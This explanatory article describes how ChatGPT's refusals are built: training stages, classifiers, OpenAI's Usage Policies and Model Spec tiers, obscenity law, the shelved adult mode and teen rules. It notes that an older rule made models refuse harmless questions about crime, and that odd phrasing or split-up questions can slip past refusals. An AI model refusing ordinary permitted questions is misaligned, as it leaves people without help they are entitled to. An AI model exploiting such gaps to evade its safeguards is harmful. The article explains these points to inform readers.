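# How ChatGPT is trained to refuse illegal and obscene content

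## What ChatGPT's guardrails are and where they act

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. A user types a request, and a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, writes the reply. OpenAI's policies forbid some replies, including help with violent crime, sexual content involving minors and gratuitous gore. Disallowed content is anything these policies forbid, whether or not it is illegal, so a gory description can be disallowed even in a country where it is legal. A guardrail is any part of the system, trained into the model or added around it, that is meant to keep ChatGPT from producing disallowed content.

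In September 2026, OpenAI summarized its approach to ChatGPT's guardrails as refusals trained into the model, system-wide classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), and offline work to detect and disrupt threats. Filtering of the training data comes before all of these. ChatGPT needs so many guardrails because of how language models are made.

### A model that only continues text

Training starts with a phase called pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) offers the example "instead of turning left, she turned ___". More exactly, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. In symbols, it estimates

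$$P(x_t \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

the probability of token $x_t$ given all the tokens before it. Training compares the estimate with the token that really followed and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the error, which a formula called the loss function measures. OpenAI (2023), in an explainer for general readers, put the scale at trillions of words and the time at months on a supercomputer. To write, the finished model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

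No term in that expression depends on whether a text is lawful or decent, and the training text contains plenty that is neither. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023), a primer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that much of the text behind large language models comes from the open internet, and that there is so much of it that even the developers cannot see everything in it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than ten trillion tokens of text for that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected. OpenAI gives no figure for how much crime or pornography the raw collection holds. It does describe screening the collection for illegal content and running classifiers against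 sexually explicit material, which would be unnecessary if the raw text contained neither. Crime also appears in legitimate sources such as court records, news reports and novels.

A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model, and it continues the text of a request instead of answering it. OpenAI explained that the GPT-4 base model, given the words "write a story about a princess", usually extends the sentence with something like "who loves horses" instead of writing the story. It likewise continues a request for bomb-making instructions with whatever tended to follow such words in its training text, which might be instructions, more questions or an angry reply from a forum moderator. It might also produce a refusal, since people refuse things in writing too, but training to predict text does not by itself teach the model to prefer refusing.

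OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a base model has no safeguards against hateful or violent output. That may be less true now. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI attributes part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in the composition of the pre-training data.

### The vocabulary of training

Supervised learning trains a program on inputs paired with correct outputs. For example, a program can learn to estimate house prices from past sales. Each sale pairs a description of a house with its sale price, and training adjusts the program until its estimates are close to the recorded prices.

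Fine-tuning is further training of a generally trained model on a smaller, more specialised set of data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data are prompts paired with the answers the model should give, and each pair is called a demonstration.

A classifier assigns a text or an image to a category, usually with a score. An email spam filter is an example. It was trained on messages that people had marked as spam or ordinary mail, so it is also a product of supervised learning.

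In reinforcement learning, the model tries something, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well, without a correct output to copy. A dog learns to sit on command in much the same way, because sitting has earned it biscuits. (OpenAI compared the whole making of ChatGPT to dog training, and admitted that the analogy is imperfect.) A demonstration in supervised learning shows the model one good answer written in advance, whereas a score can apply to any answer the model produces, including ones no trainer thought of. But the model learns to earn the score, so a badly designed score rewards answers that people do not want, as Ji and colleagues point out.

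People cannot rate every answer over a long training run, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate a new answer. Reinforcement learning that uses these predictions as scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 series model on conversations in which human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts. Trainers then ranked alternative answers by quality, and OpenAI used the rankings to train reward models for several rounds of reinforcement learning.

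### One request on its way through the system

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT how to build a bomb, an example that OpenAI itself has used.

The earliest guardrail acted before the user typed anything, when OpenAI filtered the training data. For Astra, OpenAI names keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) singles out child sexual abuse material as something the company filters from training data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) claims only that the company's classifiers help to "prevent or reduce" the use of harmful or sensitive content.

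Filtering training data does little to keep a model from learning about bomb-making. The relevant knowledge is scattered through chemistry textbooks, mining manuals and histories of war, and deleting all of them would make the model worse. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which filtering made a model less likely to generate harmful text, but the filtered versions also did consistently worse on standard tests of ability. Filters can also remove dialects and the writing of minority groups. OpenAI called filtering "too imprecise" for targeted changes and added that a model that has never been trained on some kind of material may fail to understand what it should avoid. Filtering therefore looks best suited to material that is never needed for a legitimate answer, most clearly child sexual abuse material. OpenAI relies on later stages to handle the rest.

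Once the request reaches the model, the model's answer is the guardrail that most users notice. After pre-training, OpenAI post-trains the model using the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning described above, with comparatively small, carefully built datasets. The human reviewers who rated answers for early versions of ChatGPT followed guidelines, one of which OpenAI quoted: "do not complete requests for illegal content". Nobody can write an instruction for every possible request, so the company relied on the model to generalise from the rated examples to new requests.

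ChatGPT generates a refusal token by token, just as it generates a recipe or a poem. Post-training makes a refusal very probable after a request for bomb-making instructions, but it doesn't install a switch that guarantees one, so unusual wording can produce a different answer. Newer models first write a chain of thought, which is working text produced before the reply, and OpenAI says this helps them follow its policies. Instead of refusing outright, the model can also give a safe-completion, which helps as far as the policy permits and leaves out the disallowed part. For example, a user might still learn why some compounds are unstable.

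One indication of post-training's effect is OpenAI's report that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. The figure comes from the company's internal tests and is relative, so it could mean a fall from 50 bad answers per 100 requests to 9, or from 5 to 0.9.

Separate classifiers check the request and the answer. An input filter can stop the bomb request before the model receives it, and an output filter can stop a finished answer before the user sees it. Either filter may show a refusal message, so a user cannot always tell whether the message came from the model or a filter. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI used its Moderation API, a classifier service it also offers to outside developers, to warn about or block some unsafe content. OpenAI expected it to miss some bad content and flag some harmless content.

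The most elaborate real-time checks OpenAI describes are for biological and chemical weapons risks and for cyberattacks. They can stop an answer while the model is still writing it, but a refusal about shoplifting doesn't necessarily involve them. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the versions that entered ChatGPT in August, OpenAI reports that one of the new models did worse than its predecessor on difficult tests of disallowed sexual content. To make up for this weakness, the company points to an additional system-level measure intended to keep graphic erotic material from users.

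The last guardrail is action against the account. In 2023 OpenAI listed human review of flagged incidents and, in extreme cases, suspension. According to the GPT-5.6 card, accounts that cross set thresholds in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity get deeper automated review and sometimes manual review, then extra monitoring, tighter blocking, loss of access to certain capabilities or a ban. A single question about bombs is unlikely to lead that far, since OpenAI writes of repeated attempts and patterns of escalation. OpenAI also makes external reports of attempts to upload child sexual abuse material.

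OpenAI's inferences about an account can also affect the model's answers. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users its systems have flagged as potentially high-risk. It also applies stricter limits on sexual content and graphic violence to users it believes may be under 18, through both the model's training and protections around the model.

Stacking guardrails helps most when they fail on different requests. Suppose the model wrongly answers 5 in 100 bomb requests, and the classifiers miss 10 in 100 bad answers. If these failures are independent, about 5 requests in 1,000 get through ($0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$). If the same odd phrasing defeats both guardrails, the figure rises towards 5 in 100. For this reason, OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biological misuse separately from the corresponding classifiers. OpenAI also runs its published tests of disallowed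 content on the model without the system-level safeguards, so the scores don't measure how often bad content reaches users.

### What the phrase "supervised learning" covers

People often describe ChatGPT's refusals as the product of supervised learning. That is true of some parts of the system.

| Part of the system | What it learns from | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Text in which the next token is already there | Self-supervised: the text supplies its own correct outputs |
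| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Prompts paired with the answers the model should give | Supervised |
| Reward model | Answers that people have ranked | Supervised |
| Classifiers | Texts and images with category labels | Supervised |
| RLHF | The reward model's scores for the chat model's own attempts | Reinforcement |
| Training to reason before answering | Scores for the model's own attempts | Reinforcement |
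| Keyword rules, lists of file fingerprints, account bans | Nothing, because people write the rules and lists | None |

The reward model is hard to classify because it is trained by supervised learning but used in RLHF only to guide a process that is not supervised. The classifiers are also supervised, but they don't change the chat model. In the strict sense, then, "supervised learning" explains how ChatGPT learned to refuse from demonstrations, but not the reinforcement learning that followed.

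OpenAI has only partly disclosed how it now divides the work between demonstrations and reinforcement learning. In the training section of the Astra card, OpenAI says reinforcement learning teaches its models to reason, which helps them follow its policies, but it does not mention demonstrations. That omission is weak evidence that OpenAI has dropped them, because the summary of Astra's training data lists material commissioned from experienced professionals and machine-generated examples for purposes that include instruction-following and safety. Supervised fine-tuning uses this kind of data. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

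## The written rules on crime, sexual content and graphic violence

OpenAI has to decide which outputs are acceptable before anyone can write a demonstration, rate an answer or label an example for a classifier. It publishes these decisions mainly in the Usage Policies, which set out what people may not do with its products, and the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, including when they should decline a request. The two documents are consistent on the worst material but differ elsewhere, which explains some refusals that look arbitrary to users.

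### What users may not do

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, forbid using ChatGPT for "illicit activities, goods, or services". The prohibited activities they name include threats, harassment, terrorism, fraud, breaking into other people's computer systems, and developing, procuring or using weapons. Bypassing OpenAI's safeguards is also a violation, whatever the resulting answer contains.

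For sexual content involving adults, the policies name only sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content, such as a fake nude picture of a colleague. The entries on children are much longer. OpenAI forbids child sexual abuse material (CSAM) "whether or not any portion is AI generated". It also forbids grooming (winning a child's trust in order to abuse the child), sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) and any other sexualisation of people under 18. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse* applies these prohibitions to every service the company runs. The company reports such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation.

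The listed rules don't forbid an adult from asking for an explicit love scene between consenting adults or a bloody battle scene. They mention graphic violence only to protect minors. ChatGPT may still decline such requests, because the Model Spec limits the model more strictly than the Usage Policies limit the user.

The penalties differ too. A person who breaks the Usage Policies can lose access to OpenAI's systems, but can appeal. A user whose request merely falls outside what the Model Spec permits gets a refusal or a partial answer, usually with no further consequence. OpenAI can also grant approved partners exceptions to the Usage Policies for particular uses.

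### Whose instructions count

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024. According to *Introducing the Model Spec*, one of its objectives was to "reflect well on OpenAI" by respecting social norms and the law. The version dated 27 October 2025 retains this concern. Its three aims are to empower users and developers, prevent serious harm, and protect OpenAI's "license to operate" from legal and reputational damage (OpenAI, 2025). The last aim gives OpenAI a reason to prohibit some outputs that are legal.

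The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior", but OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect it. The public text may also omit some details, although OpenAI says it is fully consistent with the behaviour it intends.

Much of the Model Spec deals with conflicts between instructions. OpenAI assigns each instruction one of five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one:

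- **Root:** fixed rules from the Model Spec and its detailed policies, which no message can override.
- **System:** rules that OpenAI can vary, for instance with the product or the user's age.
- **Developer:** instructions from companies and programmers who build applications on OpenAI's models.
- **User:** instructions from the person in the conversation, together with some defaults that this person can explicitly change.
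- **Guideline:** defaults that context alone can override. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the default against swearing.

To apply these levels, the model should gather every instruction that might be relevant, then set aside any that conflict with a higher level or that a later message at the same level replaces. Quoted text, web pages and the outputs of other programs have no authority by default. If a user pastes in a document containing the sentence "graphic torture is permitted here", the model should treat it as part of the document and not as permission.

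OpenAI's root rules mostly prohibit behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe, cause direct physical harm or violate laws. When two of them conflict, the model should default to inaction. The company also commits to "red lines" across all its deployments. Its models should never facilitate severe harms such as terrorism, torture, human trafficking, weapons of mass destruction or the creation of CSAM.

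Until September 2025, the top level was called "Platform" and ranked equally with the system level. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that the company renamed it and moved it above the system level to make clear which rules nobody can override. The change matters for sexual content and violence because a system-level rule can differ between a 15-year-old and a 40-year-old, while a root rule is the same for both.

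### Prohibited, restricted and sensitive content

The revision of February 2025 sorted disallowed content into three tiers, which the blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, summarised.

*Prohibited content* covers only sexual content involving minors. The model should not produce it in any context, including fiction, and should not translate, summarise, polish or otherwise transform it when a user supplies it.

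*Restricted content* includes sensitive personal data and information hazards, which are knowledge that could enable serious harm, such as working instructions for a weapon. The model should not supply restricted content, but it may transform what the user has already provided. For example, it may shorten a letter a user pastes in about their own medical history, because doing so discloses nothing new.

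The model may produce *sensitive content*, which includes erotica and gore, only where the context makes it appropriate, usually in science, history, news or creative writing. A historian may need an accurate account of a massacre, and a novelist may need a disturbing murder scene. The model may also transform sensitive content, for example by translating a war memoir without removing its descriptions of injuries.

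"Prohibited" has a narrower meaning in the Model Spec than in ordinary speech. OpenAI forbids the model to give bomb-making instructions or write erotica outside an appropriate context, but neither counts as "prohibited content" in the Model Spec. Quoting only this top tier can easily give the impression that the model will provide everything below it on request.

Ordinary crime, such as shoplifting, has no tier of its own. OpenAI handles requests for help with it under separate rules, including one that the model must comply with applicable laws. In its tests, the company calls this category illicit behaviour and divides it into violent and nonviolent wrongdoing.

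The sensitive tier requires the most judgement from the model. A rule against sexual content involving minors doesn't require the model to consider purpose, because no purpose makes the content acceptable. But the same gory paragraph could be appropriate in a horror story and gratuitous elsewhere, and the model often has only a sentence or two to judge by. A user who wants gore for its own sake can also claim it is a chapter of a novel, and the model cannot check whether the novel exists.

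OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since February 2025. The latest revision listed in its release notes is dated 18 August 2026. The notes mention no change to the tiers in these revisions, but they mention small edits without describing them, so the exact wording may have changed.

### Illegal, obscene and disallowed

Illegality and obscenity are separate legal questions, and OpenAI's rules don't exactly follow the law on either. People often use "illegal", "obscene" and "inappropriate" interchangeably to describe what ChatGPT refuses.

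Whether an output is illegal depends on where the user is and sometimes on what they do with it. Obscenity is a much narrower legal category. In the United States the test comes from *Miller v. California*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1973. Sexual material is obscene only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. The average person, judging by the standards of the community today, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
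2. The work shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and the applicable state law specifically defines that conduct.
3. Taken as a whole, the work lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, does not protect material that meets the test. Material must meet every condition to be obscene, so a sexually explicit novel with serious literary value is not obscene, even if most people in the community find it offensive.

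The test would make a poor rule for a chatbot. It refers to the standards of a particular community, but ChatGPT's users belong to many. It also requires judging the work as a whole. Courts can do this because they see the finished work and hear arguments from both sides, but the model has to decide whether to write the first paragraph before the rest exists. A company that wants consistent answers within seconds needs a simpler rule, which will probably also exclude a good deal of legal content.

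American obscenity law covers only sexual conduct, not graphic violence, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a case about violent video games. Since *New York v. Ferber* (1982), states have been able to ban sexual images of real children without showing that they are obscene under the Miller test, because producing them harms the child.

| Output | Position in US law | OpenAI's rule |
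|---|---|---|
| Sexual image of a real child | Illegal, whether or not it meets the Miller test | Prohibited in every context |
| Explicit description of sex between adults, written only to arouse | Usually lawful; obscene only if it meets all three conditions | Disallowed by default, as erotica |
| Description of a dismemberment with no story or purpose around it | Generally lawful, and not obscene | Disallowed, as gore without an appropriate context |
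| Help with running a real-money betting game | Lawful in some states, usually with a licence | Forbidden use under the Usage Policies |
| Explanation of how burglary differs from robbery | Lawful | Permissible |

The erotic passage and the description of dismemberment are legal, but OpenAI disallows them. The question about burglary is about crime but wouldn't help anyone commit one. The same is true of questions about how long fraud sentences last, how detectives estimate when someone died, or why a famous bank robbery failed. A guardrail based only on subject matter would block all these questions, along with much of what law students and crime novelists need.

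Amendments to the European Union's AI law ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from 2 December 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). OpenAI's policies already forbid CSAM and non-consensual intimate content everywhere, so the bans mainly add legal consequences in the EU. The amendments leave OpenAI to decide whether ChatGPT may write erotica about fictional adults.

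### When an answer about crime becomes help with a crime

Requests about crime are difficult when an informative answer might also help a criminal. OpenAI changed its approach to these requests in 2025.

The earlier policy on illicit behaviour depended on whether an answer gave "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, and the model learned to refuse anything that came close. This rule gave people who label training examples a feature to look for, but many harmless answers resemble instructions. An explanation of how burglars choose houses, written for a homeowner, contains much the same facts as advice to a burglar. The rule could also be too permissive, since an innocent-sounding request might get a full answer, including details that would help someone do harm.

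The newer standard is whether the answer would meaningfully facilitate harm. Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars with keyless entry. Under the earlier rule, a cautious model might refuse, because any accurate reply describes a method of theft. Under the newer one, it can explain in general terms that thieves exploit weaknesses in the wireless link between the key fob and the car, and suggest ways to protect the vehicle. Newspapers and insurers already publish explanations at this level, so a thief would gain little from another. The model should leave out a list of equipment and steps for stealing a particular kind of car, because a reader could act on it.

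In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah, Brakman and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argued that a choice between full compliance and outright refusal works for openly malicious requests but is brittle when the user's intent is unclear. It works particularly badly for dual-use requests, such as questions about biology or computer security, which may have a safe general answer and an unsafe detailed one. A model that can only comply or refuse will either give the unsafe detail or withhold the safe answer. The team proposed safe-completions, a method that judges the safety of the output instead, and OpenAI used it in GPT-5.

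OpenAI then changed the Model Spec's guidance on refusal style to safe-completion in September 2025. In the release notes, it predicted "more helpful and transparent" responses near the limits of what the model may say. Transparency is important here because a partial answer, unlike a refusal, can mislead users who don't notice that the model has left something out.

Intent still matters when the user states it. If someone writes that they plan to steal a neighbour's car tonight and asks which streets have cameras, the model should withhold practical help, because information that would be harmless to a resident now advances a specific crime. The model can still discuss the consequences or suggest a lawful way to settle any dispute behind the plan. OpenAI uses a request for help in harming another person as its example of a conflict between serving the user and preventing harm, and it gives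 the model specific categories in which to refuse or answer only in part.

A user who claims to be a locksmith or a police officer may be lying, and the model can't check. A claim of good intentions can make an ambiguous question easier to interpret, but it can't make dangerous instructions safe, because they will work equally well for anyone who reads them. This is probably the best argument for a standard based on the output, since the model can always examine its own answer.

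One weakness of the standard is that "meaningfully" is a matter of degree. Two careful people could disagree about how much a given paragraph would help a thief who already has internet access. The answer depends partly on what is easy to find elsewhere, and the model may lack that information. Severity also matters, since a small contribution to a mass poisoning is worse than a large contribution to shoplifting. Another weakness is that a patient user can divide a project into questions that each look harmless, so the model has to evaluate its answers together over the whole conversation.

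Even so, the change looks like an improvement for most people who ask about crime. Far more of them are worried car owners, students and writers than car thieves, and the earlier rule mainly hindered people with innocent reasons for asking. The written standard only describes what OpenAI wants, so finding out how well the models have learned the distinction requires testing.

### The delayed "adult mode"

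OpenAI's written rules on sexual content for adults have loosened more than ChatGPT's behavior has. The gap began with the Model Spec revision of 12 February 2025, which OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented as a commitment to users' freedom to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions", while keeping guardrails against real harm.

In *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, Wilkins later quoted the sentence that attracted most attention, "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited", and contrasted it with OpenAI's previous stance against all sexual content. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported at the time that the company was considering a setting for adults. But the February text moved erotica only to the sensitive tier. This gave novelists and sex educators more freedom, but a user who simply wanted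 erotica could still expect the model to decline.

In mid-October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, with the launch planned for December. He wanted to "treat adult users like adults", according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026), and the change was part of a wider introduction of age checks. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, reported that Altman said the mode would not turn ChatGPT into a porn generator.

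Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, spoke out against the plan. The company later dismissed her. Thubron reported that OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a sex discrimination allegation, which Beiermeister denies, and said it was unrelated to her opposition. Investors were also uneasy. Industry experts outside the company warned that the feature could expose users to exploitative content and complicate moderation, according to Republic World's *What Is ChatGPT’s ‘Erotic Mode’*.

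OpenAI then began to delay adult mode. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo and told teams to concentrate on the core of ChatGPT until the first quarter of 2026, according to press reports recounted in Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. An OpenAI executive gave that quarter as the new target for adult mode. In January the company introduced age prediction worldwide, and in February Android Authority found evidence of an unreleased feature called "Naughty chats".

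Early in March 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson announced another delay to ChatGPT's adult mode, without giving a new date. The company wanted to work first on intelligence, personality and personalisation, which it considered a higher priority for more users. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes the spokesperson as adding, "We still believe in the principle of treating adults like adults". Later that month OpenAI put the mode on indefinite hold. Thubron linked the decision to the company's shift towards business customers and away from what it called "side quests". OpenAI had scrapped Sora, its video-generation app, less than a week earlier.

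The hold appears to have lasted. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column from 6 September, reported that the project still had no launch date and that the existing restrictions still applied to requests for erotica. The Usage Policies that took effect in November do not mention an adult mode. The extra safeguard against graphic erotic material introduced with GPT-5.6 is also consistent with erotica remaining off limits.

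#### The case for adult mode

The first argument for the mode is that most erotica about consenting adults is lawful to write and read, and adults can buy it in bookshops. A general-purpose writing tool that withholds it puts a 50-year-old romance novelist under much the same limits as a teenager. OpenAI's own principles also support the mode, since the Model Spec lists maximising helpfulness and freedom first and limits restrictions to cases where there is a reason for them.

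In practice, a blunt limit on erotica also tends to block related subjects. Tom's Guide expected the mode to allow conversations about sexuality, sexual health and relationships that the existing safeguards restrict. People may find it easier to ask a chatbot about these subjects than a doctor or a friend, and a refusal can leave them without an answer. Republic World reported that some supporters thought OpenAI could run the mode responsibly if the safeguards were strict enough.

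#### The case against it

Opponents often cite Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which has looser limits on sexual content. Users prompted it to "undress" people in photographs, most of them women and some apparently minors, and the resulting pictures spread on X. According to Thubron, xAI changed the product after threats of legal action and bans in some regions. Shrivastava thought ChatGPT's adult mode might carry a similar risk.

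The worst of the Grok scandal involved images of real people who had not consented, and OpenAI's policies forbid such images for everyone. Erotic text about invented adults has no comparable victim. The scandal is good evidence that users will push a permissive system towards abuse and that a company can quickly lose control of the results. It is weaker evidence against a mode limited to written fiction, if OpenAI could keep it within that limit.

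A more direct problem is that the mode would depend on keeping minors out, and age prediction makes mistakes. Some adults complained in early 2026 that ChatGPT had misclassified them as teenagers. That error is annoying but safe, while the opposite error would give a child access to erotica. Stricter checks would reduce this risk, but they would also require more adults to prove their age, perhaps with documents they would not want linked to the erotica they read.

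Another objection is that users may become attached to the chatbot. On 27 October 2025, about two weeks after Altman's announcement, OpenAI added a root-level section to the Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties". According to OpenAI's release notes, it discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if a user sees the assistant as a companion. Erotic conversation with a chatbot that remembers the user and adapts to their tastes could easily encourage such reliance. A fixed erotic story is much less of a concern because it doesn't respond to the reader. OpenAI also faces lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in users' suicides, which gives it another reason to be careful with intimate conversations.

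The two sides disagree mainly about whether OpenAI can separate adults from minors, and fiction from companionship, reliably enough, and less about the principle. The indefinite hold doesn't settle that question, because OpenAI publicly explained it as a matter of priorities. After the March delay, Android Authority noted that the team did not appear to have hit technical obstacles. OpenAI has not withdrawn the principle, so it could revive the mode once it has the time or a commercial reason to build it.

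### Stricter rules for users under 18

On 18 December 2025 OpenAI added a section of Under-18 Principles to the Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists the four commitments behind them. The model should put a teenager's safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encourage teenagers to seek support from people offline, treat them as neither small children nor adults, and be open about what they can expect. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

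These general commitments lead to specific restrictions. The model should refuse sexualised or violent immersive roleplay, an extended scene in which the user and the chatbot both play characters. It should also refuse to facilitate self-harm, dangerous activities or substance misuse, or to help a teenager conceal harm. OpenAI asks for extra care with graphic or explicit content, body image and disordered eating. If a conversation shows a credible risk, the model should offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult. If the danger is imminent, it should urge the teenager to contact emergency services.

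The rules for roleplay are stricter for teenagers than for adults. If an adult writes a violent fantasy adventure with ChatGPT, the Model Spec may permit fairly bloody scenes because the context is creative. A 15-year-old who asks to act out the same scenes in the first person should get a refusal or a tamer version. The teenager can still discuss a violent novel for school, since OpenAI does not want the model to be condescending.

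The Usage Policies also prohibit people who use or build on OpenAI's models from using the services to expose minors to graphic sexual or violent content, promote unhealthy dieting or dangerous challenges to them, or help them get age-restricted goods. The policies also ban "underaged sexual or violent roleplay." OpenAI applies similar limits to its other products. In its Atlas web browser, for example, safe search is on by default for teenagers and hides explicit links, according to OpenAI's comparison of adult and teen settings.

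OpenAI first applied its teen protections to people who gave an age under 18 at sign-up and to accounts under parental controls. It then began using age prediction to find other users under 18. When the company is unsure of a user's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to the under-18 experience, so adults whom the system misjudges are restricted until they verify their age. The latest recorded revision of the Model Spec, in August 2026, clarified which kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers. It accompanied a version of the product called ChatGPT for Teens.

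In early independent testing of that version, Common Sense Media, an American child-safety group, found that guardrails OpenAI had promised were not working as described, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported on 7 October in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. The chatbot failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. OpenAI's rules for teenagers are among the strictest and most detailed it has published, so the failures are more likely to come from how the company trained the chatbot to follow the rules and enforced them than from the rules themselves.

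## Learning to refuse from written examples

OpenAI's written rules affect ChatGPT's answers only after the company turns them into training data. For the original ChatGPT, the first step was supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. Many demonstrations teach ordinary skills, such as summarising an article, while others teach the model to refuse requests.

### What a demonstration looks like

A demonstration of refusal pairs a disallowed request with a courteous refusal. If the prompt asks for a forged doctor's note to show an employer, a trainer might write, "I can't help with forging a doctor's note. If you're too ill to work, I can help you write to your manager." The answer declines one specific thing, doesn't accuse the user and offers a lawful alternative. It doesn't state the underlying rule, so the model has to learn from many such pairs what the refused requests have in common.

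Datasets from outside OpenAI show how much demonstrations can vary. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a collection of dialogues each based on a web page that a classifier had marked as significantly harmful. In each dialogue, a user asks for something in a category such as fraud, hacking, physical harm or sexual content, and the assistant refuses politely but firmly and explains what harm the request could do.

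The refusals can also be much plainer. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) paired 80 harmful requests with only eight short refusals, used in rotation, and 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers. The harmless examples are necessary because a model trained only on refusals can lower its training error by refusing everything.

### Who wrote the examples, and under what guidelines

Trainers wrote both sides of ChatGPT's first training conversations and could use a model's suggestions when writing the assistant's part. OpenAI then mixed these conversations with the demonstrations from InstructGPT, an earlier model, which it had converted into dialogues. The launch post doesn't give the number of conversations or the share that contained refusals.

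More is known about the guidelines for reviewers, the people who rated the model's answers. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), OpenAI released part of them in February 2023, in a three-page document dated July 2022 that covers political and controversial topics as well as the internal workflow. Kopytoff (2023) reported some of its instructions in *‘I can’t answer that’*. If a user asks for porn, ChatGPT should reply, "I can't answer that." It should also decline to produce content that promotes hatred of a protected group or that "promotes or glorifies violence". It may describe the arguments that historical people and movements made for genocide or terrorism, but it shouldn't argue for them in its own voice.

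The guidelines cover only a few categories, so reviewers inevitably meet cases that fit none of them. OpenAI held weekly meetings to answer reviewers' questions and clarify its guidance. It revised the guidelines in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, using what it had learned from the launch.

OpenAI's account covers the people who rate answers but doesn't specify whether the trainers who wrote demonstrations used the same document. They probably worked from something similar, since a demonstration that broke the reviewers' rules would teach the model to give answers that reviewers would later rate poorly. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI wanted to share its guidelines more openly but was wary of users "gaming" its systems.

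OpenAI disclosed much more in May 2024, when it published the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024). It said researchers and data labellers would use the document as guidelines when creating data for RLHF. OpenAI had not yet used the draft in that form, but parts of it came from documentation already used for RLHF. The Model Spec is therefore indirect evidence of what the earlier, mostly unpublished instructions contained.

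### How training uses an example

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the trainer's answer more probable. For one demonstration, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the trainer's answer, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to a token, given its current internal numbers $\theta$. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 1, and the amount it adds grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

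Suppose the target answer is "I can't help with that" and each word is one token. Before fine-tuning, the model gives "I" a probability of 0.02, because most replies to such a request in its training text began differently. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, $-\log 0.02 = 3.91$. If training raises the probability to 0.90, the loss falls to $-\log 0.90 = 0.11$. The table continues the example with invented probabilities for the remaining words.

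| Word | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| can't | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| help | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| with | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| that | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Whole answer | 0.0009 | 7.05 | 0.76 | 0.28 |

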